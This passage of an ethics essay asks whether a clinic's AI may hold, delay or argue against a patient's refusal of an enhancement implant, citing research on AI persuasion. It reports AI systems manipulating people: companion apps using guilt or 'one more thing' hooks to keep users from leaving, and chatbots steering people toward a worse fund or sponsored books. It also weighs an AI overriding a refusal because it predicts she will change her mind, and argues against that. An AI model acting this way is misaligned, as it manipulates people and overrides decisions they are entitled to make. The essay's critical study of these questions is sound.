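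Ruth may not argue back, either. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their views more. Many people assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. If Ruth assumes this too, she may let a bad argument go unchallenged, and the AI could mistake her silence for agreement. Some teaching might help people resist, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports, but a clinic can hardly require patients to take such a lesson before they may refuse.

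One long conversation may also be worse than months of hints. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade, but the gap is very large. A clinic that worries about pressure should therefore closely examine what its AI says in the minutes after a refusal, as well as how often it writes.

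Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Ruth's clinic comes close to forcing her into one, since she has to talk to its AI to refuse. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world. That is a good reason to doubt predictions about elections, where voters can ignore a campaign's chatbot, but it is less reassuring about a patient who has already opened a conversation with the clinic. But Ruth has probably thought more about her own body than the volunteers had about the policies, so she may be harder to persuade.

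The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would reassure someone who had changed her mind about a tax, but Ruth could agree on Monday, have the operation on Thursday and return to her earlier view within months. If the AI has argued for the implant, the clinic has a strong reason to leave some time between her agreement and the surgery.

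A night's silence might therefore trouble Ruth less than fifteen minutes of argument. A defender of short holds can fairly say that the strict position ranks the two in the wrong order. The better response is to limit the warning. The AI could record Ruth's refusal first, then tell her in a sentence that the trials found no link with cancer, say where she can check this, and stop. She would not have to win an argument to get what she asked for. A word limit alone would not be enough, because in *Just the Facts* an AI that used about half as many words still changed beliefs about as much. The limit should be on the subject, so that the AI may correct the belief behind her refusal but not add other reasons to accept.

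### How AI systems respond to people who want to leave

Some AI products already resist when a user says goodbye, a much smaller refusal than turning down enhancement. Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and their makers usually earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond to a goodbye. Another AI played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each app.

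On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used guilt, neediness or some other emotional tactic to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none of these tactics. The companies that design chatbots therefore have a good deal of control over whether they behave this way.

In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot wished them well, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average. The most effective alternative was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept them for 98 seconds. Curiosity, but not enjoyment, helped explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. In three-quarters of them,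 the person repeated that they were leaving.

Many honest warnings also begin with "One more thing." Ruth's AI could tell her that it has something important to say before it records her answer, and she might stay ten minutes to find out what it is. It should instead state the fact in the message that confirms her refusal. Saying goodbye to a chatbot matters far less than refusing surgery, but a company that measures its AI by how many conversations end in a booking would have a similar motive to prolong them.

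Such problems seem to be much rarer in ordinary use of a general assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. These cases were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

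These figures do not measure how often Claude resists when a user says no. In many of the worrying conversations, users themselves asked the AI to decide for them. Some sent personal messages the AI had written and later regretted it, because the words did not feel like their own. If Ruth has got used to asking an AI what to say to her daughter and whether to change jobs, its opinion of the implant may settle the matter even if it doesn't press her.

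Users rated conversations with moderate or severe warning signs higher than average. A patient whom an AI has talked into an implant may likewise rate it highly, so a clinic cannot rely on satisfaction scores to find out whether its AI respects people's decisions.

### Pausing before acting and before refraining

Developers can write rules for when an AI pauses or asks. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its general-purpose models, tells Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". In its example, a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong. Claude may say so, but should then try to fix it the programmer's way. Claude should also care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

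The constitution warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, which is the old worry about acting on a person's "real will". Together, these instructions are close to the strict position with a confirmation step, in which the AI may disagree with Ruth once and check what she meant, and then does as she says.

But the clinic would also give the AI instructions. Under the constitution, Claude should generally follow a company's unusual instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, but give the company less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm increases. The AI might take an instruction to keep every offer open for seven days after a refusal as ordinary office procedure, but it should not see an instruction to leave a booked operation in place for those seven days that way. Askell and colleagues also say that there are some user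 entitlements companies cannot override, and admit that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

People often want an AI to check with them before it does something drastic, such as deleting files or sending money. Checking helps the AI avoid doing something to a person that she does not want, so it makes sense for the AI to wait before operating. The same reason doesn't support checking a refusal of ten extra years, even if the refusal seems equally drastic, because waiting to cancel the operation risks performing it on someone who does not want it.

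Two passages in the constitution also favor caution, although neither concerns patients. Claude needs less proof of who sent an instruction if the instruction only makes it more careful. And if Anthropic tells Claude to stop, it should, partly because stopping is rarely harmful. The same reasoning applies in the clinic. An impostor who accepts the implant in Ruth's name could put her through surgery she didn't agree to, while one who refuses it only makes her book another appointment. The AI should therefore want much better proof that an acceptance came from Ruth than that a refusal did.

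Refraining can require the AI to act. By the time Ruth refuses, an AI that runs errands on its own may have booked an operating theatre, ordered the implant and arranged for a driver to collect her. These plans would go ahead if the AI simply did nothing more, so it has to undo them. Stopping is rarely harmful, but the fainting example shows that it can be. If a sudden stop would injure Ruth, the AI should bring things to a safe halt and explain why that takes a few minutes.

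### An adviser that profits from a yes

Mill set out an argument for restricting people who make a living by encouraging a vice, and it fits a clinic's AI very well. The argument is that society loses nothing if people make their own choices, wisely or foolishly, "as free as possible from the arts of persons who stimulate their inclinations" for gain. Mill thought this argument had considerable force.

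Mill was writing about trades that society considered harmful, and a longer healthy life is not a vice. But his worry about the seller's motive applies even to a good product if the seller gains whether or not the buyer does.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) shows how much the motive can matter. Participants chose between two imaginary funds, one of which would leave them better off however the market moved, though this was hard to see. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by 23.6 percentage points. When instructed to promote the worse fund, it lowered that share by 29.3 points. Human advisers with a bonus at stake also steered people, but less effectively.

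A line at the top of Ruth's screen saying that the AI works for the clinic would probably do little to protect her. In one version of the experiment, participants learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice, and it influenced them just as much. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found something similar when people chose a free e-book. Of those using an ordinary search engine, 22.4 percent picked a sponsored title, compared with 61.2 percent of those using a persuasive chatbot. Labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect.

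The fund experiment also shows the downside of a ban on persuasion, since the honest chatbot kept many people from making a bad choice. But everyone in that experiment wanted more money, so the researchers could say which fund was better without asking anybody. Nobody can rank a life with the implant above a life without it in the same way. A clinic that cites the chatbot's good results has to assume that life with the implant is better.

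Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, expect that some companies may program AI advisers to nudge people towards whatever suits the company. They suggest certifying these advisers, much as some countries certify financial ones, and designing them to give a detailed reason for each recommendation. Certification seems more useful, because an inspector can test for omissions that a patient wouldn't notice from reading the AI's reasons.

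A simpler protection is to keep the clinic's AI, which has a sales target, out of the refusal process. It may describe the implant to Ruth when she asks about it, but she should be able to refuse by pressing a button. If she gives a reason that contains a mistake, a separate system with no sales target could send the correction.

The conflict of interest is greatest when the AI is itself the enhancement. Erler and Müller discuss AI advisers that would improve people's decisions, and brain-computer interfaces that use AI to interpret signals from the brain. Suppose Ruth has such a device and tells it she wants it gone. The product she is rejecting would then check whether her request is voluntary and decide whether to ask again, even though its maker would lose a subscription if it complied. Given the example of the companion apps, nobody should leave that check to the product. The device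 should pass her request on immediately to someone who has no financial stake in her answer.

### Predicting that she will change her mind

The best argument for letting an AI hold a refusal relies on a prediction that a nurse could not make. Suppose the AI has studied the records of everyone who has ever refused the implant, and knows Ruth well from years of conversation. It predicts that she will change her mind by the time she is sixty. If it is right, she will lose about two and a half years of life by waiting, since she would lose five by waiting ten years. A defender of the hold can say that the AI is siding with Ruth at sixty, who will have seen more of life than Ruth at fifty-five, rather than imposing its own values on her.

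Mill's passer-by also acted on a prediction of what someone wanted, so doing that cannot always be wrong. But he relied on his prediction only until the walker could answer, perhaps a minute later.

Ruth can still speak for herself and has given her answer, so her doctors don't need the AI's forecast to know what she wants. If she had a stroke and could no longer decide, they would have to work out what she would have wanted, and the forecast might be the best evidence they had.

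The forecast may also be much less reliable than its stated accuracy suggests. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people who refuse will later change their minds and 900 won't, and the AI classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. It will pick out 90 of the 100 who will change their minds, but also 90 of the 900 who won't. Half the people whose refusals it put on hold would therefore never have changed their minds.

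Better data might solve that problem, so suppose the AI is never wrong. It still matters why Ruth will change her mind. If she will change it because she learns that the cancer story is false, the AI can tell her that today. If she will change it because she becomes a grandmother and wants to see the child grow up, she is not making a mistake now, because the child does not exist yet. Her no at fifty-five and her yes at sixty could both be right. The forecast gives the AI a reason to warn her in the first case and to leave the offer open in the second, but neither case calls for a hold.

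A hold would not recover the two and a half years, because the clinic needs her consent to operate and she will not give it until she is sixty, however long the AI treats her as undecided. To save that time, the AI would have to persuade her sooner, so the argument from prediction becomes an argument for persuasion. The AI would then be testing its forecast on someone it was trying to change. Because it can turn so many opponents into supporters, its forecast that she will come to agree may simply describe what it is about to do. The clinic could test the forecasts fairly only by leaving people alone and counting how many came back.

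A deeper objection would apply even to a perfect forecast of a willing patient. Pollsters may know on the eve of an election who will win, but the winner cannot take office until people have voted. Like a vote, a refusal does something that a correct prediction of it does not. On Groll's account, Ruth's refusal is evidence about what would be good for her, but it also settles who decides. A forecast of her future answer only adds to the evidence.

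London and Heidari (2023) reach a compatible view by a different argument in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They hold that an AI assists someone only if it helps her pursue the plans that matter to her, and that revising those plans is part of living her own life. If the AI acts now on the plans it expects her to have at sixty, it serves plans she does not have and revises her plans for her. Sharma and colleagues likewise warn that an AI risks disempowering a user if it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, however good its intentions.

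The AI need not keep the forecast secret. If three in ten people who gave Ruth's reason came back within five years, she might like to know that, and the AI can offer to tell her. It should also offer the matching figure for people who accepted and later wished they had not. It should give her a forecast about herself only if she asks, because hearing that an expert system predicts she will give in could make her more likely to do so.

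Ruth could also ask the AI to act on its forecasts. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) contrast guidance that people have authorised in pursuit of their own goals with goals that someone else sets or enforces for them. If Ruth knows that she makes rash decisions when she is grieving, she might tell the AI to make her wait a week whenever it notices the signs. The AI's skill at prediction would then be useful to her, and she would have authorised the delay herself. She should be able to cancel the arrangement, though perhaps not once a week's wait has begun, unless something is happening to her body in the meantime.

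### One hold becomes everyone's rule

If a nurse leaves Ruth's refusal in a tray for a week, one patient waits. A setting in an AI applies to everybody who uses it, and Laukkonen and colleagues say that more than a billion people use AI systems directly each month. If a million people refuse the implant in a year and the AI holds each refusal for a week, they wait a total of about 19,000 years for it to accept their refusals.

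With the earlier invented figures, 100,000 of a million refusals are mistakes. After an immediate warning has corrected the mistakes it can, the hold reveals another 5,000, but if the offer stays open, all except 250 of those people would have come back anyway. During the week, 9,000 people who were right to refuse give in. A nurse with forty patients a year would probably never notice either group. A developer that chooses the setting for a million people can expect both, so it cannot call the 9,000 an accident.

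Scale also removes some of the protection people get from having different advisers. A patient who feels pressed by one doctor can go to another who is less pushy. If every clinic licenses the same AI, Ruth will meet the same hold and the same arguments wherever she goes. Mill feared something like this in education. He wanted the state to ensure that children were taught, but thought any schools it ran should be only "one among many competing experiments", because a single system would mould people to be alike. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly want many centres of oversight for AI, rather than one institution that decides for everyone what a good life requires.

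A shared rule is easier to audit than the habits of individual nurses. Nobody can inspect how each nurse reacts to a refusal, but an auditor could send the AI ten thousand invented refusals in an afternoon and record how many it held, how long it argued and what it left out. The clinic could publish the results along with the rule. If the hold did more harm than good, the developer could remove it from every clinic the same day. The developer could also restore it as quickly, so patients would need to hear about any change before they next gave an answer.
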